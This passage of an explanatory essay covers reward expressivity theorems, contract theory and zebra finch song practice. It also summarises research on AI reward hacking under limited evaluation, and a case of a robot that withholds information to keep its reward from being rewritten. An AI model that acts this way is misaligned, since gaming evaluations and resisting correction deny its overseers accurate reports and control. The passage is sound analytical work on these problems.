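The search in step 3 is a linear program, so its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. This depends on letting the rewards take any real value. If Alice has to choose them from a finite list, a variant of the problem becomes NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general method.

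Inexpressible tasks don't seem to be rare. Abel and colleagues generated 200 random tasks for each setting, each task a set of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and the proportion that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know where the bird will hatch may therefore have no reward to use, even if a suitable one exists for every possible habitat.

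### Mixtures of optimal policies

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, show that a set of policies is exactly the optimal set under some Markov reward if and only if each state has a list of permitted actions and the set contains all the policies that take only permitted actions, and no others. Therefore, if two policies are optimal, so is any policy that follows one of them in some states and the other in the rest.

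This rules out "always go in the same direction" on a grid where the state is only the learner's position. Always going left and always going up would both have to be optimal, but then a policy that goes left from some squares and up from others would be optimal too. It also rules out any requirement that a policy be random. If playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is optimal, then each of the three is a permitted action, so playing rock every time is also optimal.

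The same condition also means that any policy that names one action for each state becomes the only optimum if the reward is 0 for that action and −1 for any other. If the state includes the bird's skill, one such policy is "sing while skill is below 0.8, otherwise forage". The penalty is immediate, so even a bird with γ = 0 would choose correctly between singing and foraging.

For the performance choice, this recipe would require the designer to know the right muscle commands for every note, in which case the bird wouldn't need to learn them. But the designer can use the recipe for the time choice and the quality rule for the performance choice. Suppose that below a skill of 0.8, the reward is 1 + q for singing and 0 for foraging, and that from 0.8 upwards, it is q for singing and 3 for foraging. At any given skill, better songs get a higher reward. A beginner always prefers singing, and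 a skilled bird always prefers foraging. A far-sighted bird doesn't gain by staying unskilled, because the reward for foraging once its skill reaches 0.8 is higher than any reward it could get below that level.

So one fixed Markov reward solves the practice problem at every discount factor, if the state includes skill and the designer controls the reward for food as well as for song. But food then brings the bird no reward until it can sing, so a real bird would probably starve. A reward that solves the stated problem may be easy to write down and still be useless because the animal has other needs.

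### A fixed share of the time

A designer may want the bird to divide its time in a certain proportion, for example to practise on 30 percent of steps. Start with a bird that has only one state and practises with probability p. If practice pays r_P and foraging pays r_F, its expected return is

$$J(p) = \frac{p\,r_P + (1-p)\,r_F}{1-\gamma}$$

Total reward is a linear function of p, the share of effort the learner spends on practice rather than foraging. If practice gives more reward than foraging, the best share is 100 percent, and if it gives less, the best share is zero. A share of 30 percent is optimal only when the two rewards are equal, and then every other share is optimal too. Adjusting the rewards therefore can't make a mix of practice and foraging the only optimum.

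With many states, the return is still linear in the time spent on each state and action. Let d(s, a) be the expected number of times the learner takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Then

$$J = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

Skalse and Abate use this decomposition in their proofs. The visit counts that a learner can achieve form a solid with flat faces, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. A linear function on such a solid can have a unique maximum only at a corner. So practising on 30 percent of steps can be the bird's unique optimum only if some deterministic policy produces that share, which requires the state to include something that changes over time.

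The simplest addition to the state is a clock that records each bout's position within a block of ten. The policy "practise on bouts 1 to 3, forage on 4 to 10" then specifies one action per state, so some reward makes it the only optimum. But this reward enforces a particular timetable, and the designer may care only about the share of bouts spent practising. If practice on bouts 4 to 6 would be equally acceptable, a reward that makes both timetables optimal must permit either action on each of the first six bouts. Practising on all six is then optimal, and so is never practising.

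The state also needs a count of the practice bouts so far in the block if the reward is to express the share itself. The reward can then be 1 at the end of any block with exactly three practice bouts and 0 otherwise, which makes the timetables with three practice bouts the only optimal ones. A bird that practises with probability 0.3 at each bout averages the right share, but it practises exactly three times in only about 27 percent of blocks. A short-sighted bird would ignore the reward until the last bout, so for such a bird the designer should immediately penalise a fourth practice bout, or a foraging bout that leaves too few bouts to reach three.

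The bird's energy store can serve as a counter. Suppose each foraging bout adds 3 units to the store and each practice bout uses 7. Practice earns a reward of 1, foraging earns 0, and starting to practise with fewer than 7 units incurs a penalty of 10. A bird that starts with an empty store forages three times, practises, forages twice, practises, forages twice more and practises again. The store is then back at zero, and three of the ten bouts were practice. This schedule is optimal at any discount factor because the bird practises as soon as its energy allows.

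The 30 percent here depends on the rates at which the bird gains and uses energy, not on the size of the reward for practice. If foraging brought in 7 units a bout, the same reward would produce 50 percent. For a real animal this may be better than a fixed share, since the bird would practise more when food was plentiful.

### Constraints and rewards that keep changing

The clock, counter and hunger solutions change only the state, and the reward is still one number from a fixed rule. Another approach keeps the state the same and adds a constraint, so that the bird maximises food while practising at least 30 percent of the time. The one-state bird then does best by practising with a probability of exactly 0.3.

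*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2020 result by Csaba Szepesvári that constraints like this one generally cannot be converted into an ordinary reward. Suppose the bird receives a reward of 1 for foraging and λ for practice. It never practises if λ is below 1, always practises if λ is above 1, and has no preference if λ equals 1. A designer can instead adjust λ during learning, raising it when the bird practises too little and lowering it when it practises too much, but then the rule for the reward is no longer fixed.

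Tom Zahavy and colleagues studied a broader class of goals in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021), where the objective is a curved function of the visit counts. For example, the bird's goal could be to minimise (x − 0.3)², where x is the share of time it has spent practising. Their method replaces this problem with a series of ordinary reward problems, and sets each reward from the slope of the objective at the learner's current behaviour. For the bird, the reward for practice minus the reward for foraging is 0.6 − 2x. This difference is 0.4 at x = 0.1, zero at x = 0.3 and −0.4 at x = 0.5.

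At the target, the reward gives the bird no reason to prefer 30 percent to any other share. The bird stays there because any drift changes the reward and pushes it back. If x is the share over the bird's life so far, a bird that takes the more rewarding activity at each bout will switch back and forth, and its average will settle at 30 percent. In effect, the reward rule contains a counter that the bird can't see. Reward is enough for these goals only if it keeps responding to what the learner has done.

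In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton similarly propose rewards that adapt to a user. The user states a goal, such as getting fitter. A learned function computes a reward from measurements such as heart rate, and the user's feedback corrects that function over time. The learner still receives one number per step, but the rule for computing it changes during learning. This allows a ratchet effect if users become harder to satisfy as the learner improves.

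### One number or several

Peter Vamplew and colleagues answered Silver and colleagues in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022). According to Skalse and Abate, they argue on grounds of biology, safety and feasibility that learners with several rewards are a better foundation for general intelligence. The mathematical part of the dispute concerns what several rewards can express that one cannot.

Skalse and Abate consider a single learner with several rewards, where a designer ranks policies by combining the returns under some rule. They show that a single Markov reward can reproduce this ranking only if a weighted sum of the separate rewards also does. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes every other rule, such as judging a policy by its worst return, counting how many returns reach a threshold, or giving one reward absolute priority over another. They require the whole ranking to match,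 not only the best policy. Learners in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

The songbird shows how little a weighted sum can do. Give the quality rule, q, a weight of w₁ and the need rule, 1 − q, a weight of w₂. The total is

$$w_1 q + w_2(1-q) = w_2 + (w_1 - w_2)\,q$$

This amounts to a constant plus a reward for either good songs or bad ones, depending on which weight is larger. The short-sighted bird failed under both kinds of reward in the worked model.

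Constraints on several rewards can do more. Shuwa Miura proved in 2022 that they can separate acceptable from unacceptable policies in cases where no single Markov reward can. "Exactly once a day" is such a case. Pay 1 for singing, and let γ = 0.9 between morning and evening. In one day SS earns 1.9, SF earns 1, FS earns 0.9 and FF earns 0. Requiring the total to be at least 0.9 and at most 1 selects SF and FS and rejects the other two. (The upper limit counts as a second reward, of −1 for singing, with a lower limit of its own.)

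Byrnes's bird example doesn't fit either position neatly. Vamplew and Miura consider one learner that receives several numbers and needs a rule for combining them, but nothing combines the bird's two signals. The theorem about weighted sums therefore doesn't apply to Byrnes's solution. It also doesn't show that a bird needs two signals, since a richer state worked too.

Silver and colleagues write that a single reward can represent risk-averse preferences, whereas Skalse and Abate prove that it cannot express the standard ones. The two statements are compatible because they concern different kinds of reward. Skalse and Abate consider Markov rewards and require the result to hold for every conceivable trajectory, with γ of at least 0.5. Under those conditions, the only way to transform a return without changing how it orders trajectories is to rescale it and add a constant, but risk aversion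 requires a nonlinear transformation. In Silver and colleagues' framework, the environment that issues the reward can depend on the whole history. Much of the disagreement about scalar reward seems to come from whether the reward can depend on past events.

Skalse and Abate also discuss goals about what a learner could do, rather than what it does. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". For any given environment, an ordinary reward can express such a goal, but no single reward expresses a nontrivial one in every environment. "I want to be able to sing well", one of the remedies that Byrnes rejected, looks like a goal of this type. A designer who knew exactly how practice affects this bird could list the states in which it can sing well and reward those, but the list would be wrong for a bird that learned differently.

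### The axioms behind a single reward

Bowling and colleagues set out to find exactly which goals fit the reward hypothesis. They treat a goal as a preference between lotteries over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. Five axioms are necessary and sufficient for a Markov reward to express the goal:

- Completeness: any two lotteries are comparable, even if the verdict is indifference.
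- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery C, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a number γ(t) between 0 and 1.

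The first four axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for expected utility. They alone guarantee a reward, equal to the change in utility at each step, but computing it may require remembering the entire history. The fifth axiom makes a Markov reward possible. It also lets the discount factor depend on the step, so the theorem covers discounted, average and episodic returns.

Which axiom a time-share goal breaks depends on what the designer means by 30 percent. If the goal is for the expected share to be as close to 30 percent as possible, it breaks independence. This goal ranks a life with no practice above a life of nothing but practice, since 0 is closer to 30 than 100 is. Independence requires the same ranking when each life has a 30 percent chance of occurring and a life with no practice occurs otherwise. But the ranking reverses, because the mixture that includes the all-practice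 life has an expected share of exactly 30 percent, while the other still has 0.

If the goal is for every ten-bout history to contain exactly three practice bouts, the first four axioms hold, because the designer can give such histories a utility of 1 and all others 0. The fifth axiom fails, because it allows an added step to weaken or erase a preference but not to reverse it. Let A be nine bouts with two of practice, and B nine bouts with three. Adding a practice bout at the beginning makes A better, since A then has three practice bouts and B has four. Adding a foraging bout there instead makes B better, since B still has three and A has only two.

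This difference affects the remedy. Bowling and colleagues point out that some goals that break the fifth axiom, including a risk-averse one, become expressible once the designer's observations include more of the history. They also cite follow-up work by Abel and others in which a simple way of constructing states resolves the "exactly once" type of counterexample. Adding a counter to the state does the same for the time-share goal. A counter can't fix a violation of independence, because that axiom concerns comparisons between lotteries, so the goal about expected shares still can't be expressed exactly. A designer can avoid the problem by setting a stricter goal, that three in ten bouts in every block be practice, which also makes the expected share 30 percent.

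Bowling and colleagues note that using several rewards to express more goals means breaking at least one axiom, so defenders of scalar reward can reply that the goals it leaves out are irrational. That reply seems fair for some constrained goals, which can break both independence and continuity. It is much less persuasive for goals that break the fifth axiom, since there is nothing irrational about wanting three practice sessions in ten and not caring which three.

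### What an optimal policy leaves out

All these theorems compare policies by their returns, but don't address whether a learner will find the best one. Abel and colleagues explicitly set aside the effect of reward on the learning process. In their one learning experiment, they designed a reward for two acceptable policies in a small grid with a goal, a fire and a 35 percent chance of slipping. A standard learning algorithm soon found an acceptable policy with it. Under the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the learned policies ended slightly short of perfectly matching an acceptable policy, on average over 50 runs. Abel and colleagues attribute the quick learning to the knowledge in the acceptable policies, so the comparison doesn't suggest that designed rewards are better for learning in general.

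The omission matters more for the practice problem, because practice happens while the learner is replacing a worse policy with a better one. A policy includes how to produce each note, so a singer following the best policy under the quality rule would sing perfectly on the first morning and have no need to practise. The theorems can cover practice only if the designer builds it into the environment, by making skill part of the state and singing an action that raises it, as in the worked model. Even then, they fully cover only the choice of how to spend time. Whether better songs raise the bird's skill depends on its learning rule, and theorems about optimal policies take that effect as given.

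## Contract theory: which actions an incentive can make a worker choose

The expressivity theorems assume that the designer can attach a reward to any state and action. An employer rarely can, because she sees what a worker produces but not how hard he tries. Effort is also a burden to him. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. The principal (the employer) sets a payment rule, and the agent (the worker) chooses the action that suits him best under it.

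*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives a small example. A worker can slack, which costs him nothing and produces 0. Moderate effort costs him 1 and produces 1 or 7 with equal probability. High effort costs him 2 and produces 7 with probability 5/6 and 1 otherwise. Suppose the employer pays 1 for an output of 1 and 3 for an output of 7. After subtracting his costs, the worker keeps 1 on average from moderate effort and 2/3 from high effort, so he chooses moderate effort. If the employer stops paying for an output of 1, he keeps 1/2 on average either way. Economists usually assume that he breaks ties in the employer's favour, so he chooses high effort, and the employer's average profit rises from 2 to 3.5. Dropping the payment reduces his average pay more under moderate effort, because an output of 1 is more likely there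 than under high effort.

### Actions that no payment can induce

An action is implementable if some payment scheme makes it the worker's best choice. Grossman and Hart (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, showed how to find the best way of implementing a given action, after which the employer can compare actions. But for some actions there is no scheme to find. Sekiguchi (2001), in *On the Implementability Condition in Agency Models*, restates the exact condition, which comes from Hermalin and Katz (1991), in *Moral Hazard and Verifiability*. Let action i cost the worker cᵢ and lead to outcome j with probability qᵢⱼ. The action is implementable if and only if no set of weights λₖ on the other actions, each at least zero and adding up to 1, satisfies both

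$$\sum_{k\neq i}\lambda_k q_{kj} = q_{ij}\ \text{ for every outcome } j \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{k\neq i}\lambda_k c_k < c_i$$

If such weights exist, the worker can choose among the other actions at random, using the weights as probabilities. Each outcome then occurs as often as it would under the target action, so he gets the same expected pay under every scheme, with less effort on average.

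The converse is more surprising. To implement action i, the payments tⱼ must satisfy one inequality for each alternative k:

$$\sum_j (q_{ij}-q_{kj})\,t_j \ \ge\ c_i - c_k$$

If a list of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them is a contradiction, here of the form "0 is at least some positive number". The left side of that sum is zero for all payments only when the mixture has the same outcomes as action i, and the right side is positive only when the mixture takes less effort. So an action is impossible to induce only if some mixture has the same outcomes and takes less effort.

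Suppose a violinist gives a concert every evening. If he rests during the day, he plays well with probability 0.5. Rehearsing the evening's programme costs him 1 and raises the probability to 0.8, so any bonus above about 3.3 for a good concert gets him to rehearse. Practising a difficult new technique also costs him 1 but leaves the probability for that evening at 0.5. Since practising doesn't raise his expected bonus, no bonus for that evening's concert, however large, can make him practise.

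Keeping the worker unsure how he will be paid doesn't help in this case. *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023) considers employers who commit to a set of payment schemes without telling the worker which one applies, so a cautious worker judges each action by its worst case. These contracts can induce some actions that ordinary contracts can't, because a separate scheme can deter each alternative. But they can't induce an action if another one gives exactly the same outcomes for less effort, as resting does here.

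Suppose instead that practice tires the violinist and lowers the probability of a good concert tonight to 0.4. Practice is now the action most likely to end in a bad concert, and a payment of more than 10 for bad concerts would induce it. This is the need rule from the songbird case, and it fails for the same reason. If the violinist can play badly on purpose without effort, resting on four days out of five and playing badly on the fifth also gives a good concert 40 percent of the time. Practice is no longer implementable because this mixture takes no effort.

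Most employers wouldn't pay more for worse concerts. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) shows that a scheme in which pay never falls as output rises can induce an action only if no mixture of other actions gives equally good or better outcomes with less effort on average. If practising makes today's concert worse, resting gives a better concert with less effort, so such a scheme can't induce the violinist to practise, even if the violinist never plays badly on purpose.

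Dütting and colleagues describe Gabriel Carroll's 2015 result that when an employer knows only some of her worker's possible actions, the contract with the best worst-case guarantee for her pays him a fixed share of the output. In the example with three effort levels, however, the best fixed share earns the employer 3 instead of 3.5.

The employer can induce practice by paying for tomorrow's concert, much as rewarding later performances worked for the far-sighted bird. Suppose that practising today raises the probability of a good concert tomorrow from 0.5 to 0.9. If the violinist gives tomorrow's reward a weight of γ, a bonus b for a good concert tomorrow adds 0.4γb to the value of practising. The bonus works if b is above 2.5/γ, but no bonus is large enough if γ = 0. Rewarding an outcome that the learner gives no weight to has the same effect on her choice as leaving it out of the contract,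 so short-sightedness and missing measurements cause the same failure. Adding a payment for tonight's concert would fix neither problem.

She could also measure practice and pay for it directly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how that can go wrong. In its main example, a learner can stay at an intermediate goal or go on to a final goal, which brings a large reward M but commits the learner to a very long time in an ordinary state. A learner that maximises its average reward stays at the intermediate goal even if it receives only M/20 per step there. Similarly, a violinist who is paid enough for practising has no reason to give concerts.

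### Paying for one task when the worker has two

Practice usually competes with work that the employer does measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with the debate over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests didn't measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

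In the simplest version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a building contractor divides his day between careful work, which nobody can measure, and finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure. Suppose he is happy to work 10 hours and dislikes only the hours beyond that. He doesn't mind how he splits his hours, so if the homeowner pays any bonus for finishing on time, he spends all of them on that and none on care. Suppose also that the job's value is the product of the hours spent on the two tasks. With a flat wage, he is willing to split his day evenly if the homeowner asks, and the job is worth 5 × 5 = 25. Even a tiny bonus for finishing on time reduces that to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that flat pay is the best linear scheme whenever the job is worthless without the unmeasured work, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

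Their general model allows for less extreme cases. The worker chooses an effort tᵢ for each task, at a total cost C(t) to himself and with a benefit B(t) to the employer. She sees each effort with some random error and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus of αᵢ per unit of measured effort. The best bonuses, when every task gets some effort, are

$$\alpha = \big(I + r\,[C_{ij}]\,\Sigma\big)^{-1} B'$$

- α is the list of bonuses, one per task.
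- B′ lists how much the employer gains from a little more effort on each task.
- r measures how strongly the worker dislikes uncertain pay.
- Σ describes how large the measurement errors are and how they vary together.
- [Cᵢⱼ] is a table showing how effort on task j changes the cost of a little more effort on task i.
- I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

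If the tasks don't affect each other's costs and their measurement errors are independent, each bonus is Bᵢ/(1 + rCᵢᵢσᵢ²), where σᵢ² is the variance of the error. The employer offers a smaller bonus for work she measures poorly, because the worker wants compensation for the risk that measurement error adds to his pay.

Now suppose that she can't measure task 2 at all, as with creative thinking, but the teacher does some of it willingly. He stops where a little more of it would cost him something, so C₂ = 0, where the subscript marks the rate at which cost rises with effort on task 2. If a bonus makes him put one more unit of effort into task 1, then C₂ can stay at zero only if his effort on task 2 changes by −C₁₂/C₂₂. When C₁₂ is positive, the two tasks are substitutes, which *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines as effort on one raising the marginal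 cost of effort on the other. Each unit of effort that the bonus buys is then worth B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ to the employer, and the best bonus is

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

The numerator is the benefit of more test preparation minus the value of the creative teaching it displaces. In the denominator, the bracket is how much the bonus must rise to get one more unit of effort, and rσ₁² is the cost of exposing the teacher to risk. Suppose B₁ = 4, B₂ = 6, C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1 and rσ₁² = 1. If the tasks are independent, the best bonus is 2. If C₁₂ = 0.5, it falls to about 0.57. If B₂ is also 10 instead of 6, the best bonus is negative, so the employer would do best to penalise good test scores. If the tasks are complements, with C₁₂ = −0.5 and B₂ = 6, preparing for the test makes creative teaching easier and the best bonus rises to 4.

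A reward for performance doesn't always reduce practice. If a violinist learns new techniques while preparing for concerts, a concert bonus encourages both practice and performance.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider changing the job instead of the pay. They find that the employer should make one worker responsible for each task, and put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. She can then offer strong incentives in the first job without damaging the second. Byrnes's division of the bird's brain is similar, though difficulty of measurement wasn't his reason for it. The employer can also restrict competing activities, as when a firm forbids its staff to do private business at work. In the worked model, halving the reward for food restricted a competing activity for the bird.

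In another of their models, a worker can either produce output now or look after a machine whose change in value nobody can measure. An employee doesn't own the machine, so any bonus for output makes him neglect it, and a flat wage is best. A contractor who owns the machine already has a reason to look after it, and needs a strong incentive to produce. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this helps explain why fast-food franchise owners keep at least 90 percent of sales while managers of company-owned branches typically get no explicit bonus. Skill is an asset like the machine. A far-sighted bird is like the contractor because it counts what its skill will earn later, while a short-sighted bird is like the employee.

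### Standards that rise with performance

In the worked model, a far-sighted bird graded against its own average gained by continuing to sing badly. Martin Weitzman analysed this ratchet effect in 1980 for producers whose targets rise with their past output. Suppose a worker can produce 10 units without effort, or 14 with effort that he dislikes as much as losing 1 in pay. He earns 1 for each unit above his target and loses 1 for each unit below it, and his first target is 10. If the target never changes, he works hard in both periods and has a net gain of 3 each time.

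Now suppose the second target equals his first output. If he works hard in the first period, he gains 3, then loses 1 in the second because meeting a target of 14 costs him effort and earns nothing. If he holds back, he gains nothing in the first period and 3 in the second. With a discount factor of γ, holding back is better if 3γ > 3 − γ, or γ > 0.75. If the target moves only halfway, to 12, he works hard at any discount factor.

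The target in this example follows a formula that the worker knows from the start. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985) studied a planner who can't promise to keep the same rule and revises it after learning how productive a firm is. Suppose that producing 14 units costs an able worker 1 and an ordinary worker 3, and the employer offers 2. An able worker who accepts gains 1 but reveals that he is able, so next time she offers him only 1. If he refuses and she concludes that he is ordinary, she offers 3 next time and he gains 2. He therefore refuses if his γ is above 0.5. A fixed rule would help in this case, because a binding promise to keep the original offer would remove his reason to hide his ability.

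### Paying for exploration

Practice often means trying something that works worse at first. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a worker who, in each of two periods, can shirk, use a conventional method with a known probability of success, or try a new method with an unknown one.

Suppose the conventional method succeeds half the time. The new method is equally likely to be good, succeeding 80 percent of the time, or useless, never succeeding. Its first trial therefore succeeds with probability 0.4, and one success proves that it is good. If the worker tries the new method, keeps it after a success and goes back to the old one after a failure, he averages 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.02 successes over two periods, compared with 1 if he uses the conventional method twice. The conventional method costs him 0.1 per period and the new one 0.15. Shirking costs nothing and succeeds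 a quarter of the time.

Exploring brings the worker only 0.02 more successes and takes 0.07 more effort, so an employer who pays the same for every success has to pay 3.5 per success to make it worthwhile, or about 3.57 in total. Manso's formulas give a contract that costs her about 0.45. It pays nothing for a success in the first period, 0.4 for a success that follows a failure, and about 1.03 for a second success in a row. Paying for early success would favour the conventional method, which is more likely to succeed at first. Two successes in a row are better evidence of exploring, since they happen 32 percent of the time with the new method and 25 percent with the conventional one.

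This contract pays 0.4 to a worker who fails and then succeeds, but nothing to one who succeeds and then fails. The cheapest contract even pays for an early failure when the new method takes enough effort and a first failure is stronger evidence of exploring than two successes. The second condition would hold if the new method's chance of success started at 30 percent instead of 40 and still rose to 80 after a success. Paying for failure also tempts the worker to shirk, so the employer then has to pay more for two successes as well.

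She must also promise the second-period payments in advance, because otherwise she will later pay only what the second period's effort requires. Manso proves that no series of one-period contracts can induce exploration when the new method costs more than a certain amount, as it does in this example. A bonus for early success makes the worker choose the conventional method, and a bonus for early failure makes him shirk.

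Manso's worker doesn't discount the future. The contract above pays him just enough to stop him from shirking in the first period, so he would shirk if he discounted at all. Larger late payments can correct this for a mildly impatient worker, but not for one with γ = 0. *Analytically Tractable Models for Decision Making under Present Bias* (Akagi, Marumo and Kurashima, 2023) studies people who work towards a goal over a fixed period and exaggerate the effort they face now. With a limited budget, a single reward works best when this bias is weak, but frequent intermediate rewards work better when it is strong. Some people with a strong bias start the task and then give up, even though the task hasn't changed.

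These two findings conflict for a short-sighted learner that needs to explore. It needs early rewards, but early rewards for success favour the method it already knows. To encourage exploration, the early reward would have to depend on something other than success, such as trying the new method, which the employer in Manso's model can't observe.

### What carries over to artificial learners

A designer spends nothing by giving a reward, and a standard reinforcement learner maximises its average return regardless of how much the return varies. Any result that depends on wage bills or risk aversion therefore needs another justification before it applies to such a learner. The implementability condition depends on neither, because it requires only that the learner gives up more for some actions than for others, as the bird gives up food to sing, and that the reward depends on limited information.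 In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, setting risk aversion, r, to zero reduces the denominator to 1, but the numerator still contains the effort substitution term.

The argument for flat pay applies poorly to learners. A contractor on a flat wage divides his hours as the homeowner asks because he doesn't mind how he spends them. A learner with a constant reward is also indifferent, but it has no reason to do what the designer wants unless it already has some other motive. Manso's contract also loses its main advantage, low cost, because a designer can get a far-sighted learner to explore by giving it 3.5 for every success, at no expense.

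*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward functions with incomplete contracts, which don't specify what should happen in every situation. A contract to deliver peas next Tuesday may not cover hurricanes because nobody thought of them, because drafting another clause would cost too much, or because a court couldn't verify the relevant facts. The paper draws a parallel between each of these reasons and a problem in reward design. The parallel to unverifiable facts is a reward that engineers don't yet know how to make a system learn, which is close to what Byrnes means by an infeasible incentive. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on building AI systems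 that can also draw on law and custom.

They also point out that a human worker has his own goals before anyone hires him, whereas an AI system gets its goal from the designer. But once the system pursues a reward that differs from what the designer wants, it and the designer can act strategically against each other. A robot that expects people to rewrite its reward might withhold information to keep the old one. This resembles the able worker who hides his ability, and both must foresee the revision to act this way.

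*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) calls this work mostly conceptual and formulates the designer's task as an explicit optimisation problem with a language model as the agent. The agent maximises reward plus an entropy term, which favours varied choices. With an entropy term of strength τ, the one-state bird from the expressivity theorems practises with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d/τ)), where d is the reward for practice minus the reward for foraging. Setting d to about −0.85τ makes practising 30 percent of the time the bird's only optimum, which no fixed reward could do for an agent that maximises reward alone. A small bonus also shifts only a little of this bird's effort, whereas it shifted all of the contractor's.

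In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider a person who cares about L attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources, and a system whose reward covers only J of them. They give the exact conditions under which optimising any such reward indefinitely makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. This is worse than the contractor's case, where the unmeasured work could fall only to zero. They find that the outcome can improve if the reward can refer to the full state, or if the person updates the reward over time. With updates, however, the reward is no longer fixed, which allows a ratchet effect if the system is far-sighted.

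Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply multitask theory directly to trained models. A model has a fixed budget of effort to divide among N qualities of its output, and the evaluation covers only K of them. Each quality improves with effort, but by less and less. The designer gives quality i a weight wᵢ, and the evaluation gives it a reward weight rᵢ. The model behaves as if its own weights were

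$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases}\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers quality } i\\ (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

where λ is the extent to which the evaluation, and not the designer's real goal, drives its behaviour. Unevaluated qualities lose the most weight relative to what the designer wants, so the model never gives them more effort than the designer would, and usually gives them less. Take two qualities that matter equally to the designer, and let each equal the square root of the effort spent on it. If the evaluation covers only the first, with r₁ = w₁ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the model spends 80 percent of its effort on the first quality instead of 50, and the total value falls by about 5 percent.

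Wang and Huang build much of this result into their model, although they call it inevitable for any optimised AI agent. They assume that effort on one quality never helps another, whereas in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model complementary tasks can reverse the effect. One of their corollaries, that an evaluated quality gets too little effort whenever its reward weight is below its true weight, is also wrong as stated. If r₁ is 0.8 in the example above, the first quality still gets about 76 percent of the effort, because the second quality's weight is reduced even more and the effort budget is fixed.

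They also argue that the problem grows as models get more tools. Each tool adds a quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If half of all pairs interact, 10 tools give about 32 qualities and 100 tools give about 2,575. A team that can evaluate two qualities per tool would cover about 60 percent of them with 10 tools and 8 percent with 100. The calculation assumes that every quality needs its own evaluation, which implementability doesn't require. A reward for the final outcome can induce careful use of every tool if carelessness with any of them makes a good outcome less likely.

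## Experiments on songbirds learning to sing

Theorems and contracts show what a reward could induce in an ideal learner. In young songbirds, researchers can watch a real learner make both choices while recording some of its brain signals.

A male zebra finch learns a single song by copying an adult tutor. He memorises the tutor's song by about 35 days of age. At about 30 days he begins to babble, which researchers call subsong. From about 40 days he sings plastic song, whose syllables are recognisable but still vary a lot. At around 90 days the song crystallises, meaning that it hardly changes afterwards. *Generative models of birdsong learning link circadian fluctuations in song variability* reports that this learning takes tens or even hundreds of thousands of renditions, with the bird judging his own performance by ear.

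No one rewards a young male songbird for singing. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, isolated six young males at about 47 days old, and their songs still developed into adult ones. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2021) report in *Intrinsic motivation for singing in songbirds is enhanced by temporary singing suppression* that isolated males sing hundreds of songs a day throughout their lives. Something inside the bird must therefore determine how he spends his time.

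### How much young birds practise

*Quantifying song bout production during zebra finch sensory-motor learning* (Johnson, Soderstrom and Whitney, 2002) measured daily song output once a week while young males were learning, and again when they were a year old. Output rose from its lowest level at the earliest stage to a peak in the middle, then fell. Elish (2002) adds in *FSU Study*, a press release from Johnson's university, that juveniles typically sang more than twice as many songs a day as they did as adults. *A juvenile locomotor program promotes vocal learning in zebra finches*, which followed young males from day 33 to day 65, also found that song production peaked after day 50.

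The need rule predicts only the second half of this curve, because song is worst in the first weeks, when the birds sing least. The rule could still hold if a bird of 35 days isn't yet physically able to sing for long, or if he has other skills to practise. In the locomotion study, hopping and flying peaked at around day 38, well before singing did. Additions like these let the need rule fit the data, but the data then give little reason to prefer it.

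A learning-progress reward, which is proportional to the rate of improvement, could produce the whole curve if song improves slowly at first, quickly in the middle and hardly at all by the end. It fits practice within a single day less well. *Singing activity‐driven Arc expression associated with vocal acoustic plasticity in juvenile songbird* reports that songbirds, like several other animals, practise at a steady rate through the day but improve most in the first few hours. A short-sighted bird rewarded for each improvement would sing mostly in the morning, unless he averaged his progress over several days.

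Johnson and colleagues also found that birds that sang more in the middle stage later made fewer errors in the order of their syllables. Differences in practice accounted for about three quarters of the variation in errors (r² = 0.77). Practice may have improved the birds' song, but the researchers did not assign how much each bird practised. Under the quality rule, a bird that happened to learn quickly would also sing more, because singing would be more rewarding for him.

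### The circuit that changes the song

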